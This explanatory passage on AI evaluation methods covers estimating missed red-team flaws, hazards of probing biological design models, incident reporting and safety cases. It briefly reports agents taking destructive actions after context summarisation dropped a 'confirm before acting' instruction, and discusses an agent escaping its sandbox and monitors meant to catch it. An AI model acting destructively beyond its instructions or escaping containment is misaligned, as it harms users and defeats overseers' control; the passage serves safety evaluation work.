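When a team finds few flaws, the model may have few or the team may have missed many. Having two teams search separately is one way to estimate how many were missed. In an invented example, one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 10 found by both. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Two teams with similar training will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low.

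Probing can also be dangerous. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that a red team testing a chatbot mostly checks whether the chatbot will pass on knowledge that experts already have, while a team testing a biological design model might produce a new and dangerous design. Confirming that the design is dangerous could mean making it in a laboratory. The center recommended using harmless substitutes, protecting the results from theft and deciding in advance what to publish.

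Incident reports can reveal harms that neither a list nor a red team anticipated. In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent's software may summarise earlier conversation during a long task to save space, and the summary can leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Agents have taken destructive actions after losing instructions this way, yet none of the 40 benchmarks tests for this failure. An evaluator who read the reports could write such a test in a few days.

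Incident reports are most useful for harms that are frequent, visible and reversible, so they are a poor defence against a pandemic. Collecting them can also threaten privacy if companies read users' conversations to find incidents. CDT recommended methods that show developers only anonymous, aggregated information about what users ask.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Anthropic's eight claims about misalignment in its August risk report work much the same way. Safety cases can help a team choose its next test, because they show which claims have the least support. Suppose a company argues that its agent is safe to release because it can't escape its sandbox and a monitor would catch it if it did. If the company has tested the sandbox fifty times but has never tested the monitor, it should test the monitor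 next, even if no published list has a category for monitors.

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to release the model, and a well-organised argument can hide a bad assumption. CDT's advice that developers involve independent experts in risk assessment applies here too, since those experts have less at stake in the result than employees do. They are most useful before testing begins, when the team still has time to test any missing claims they point out.
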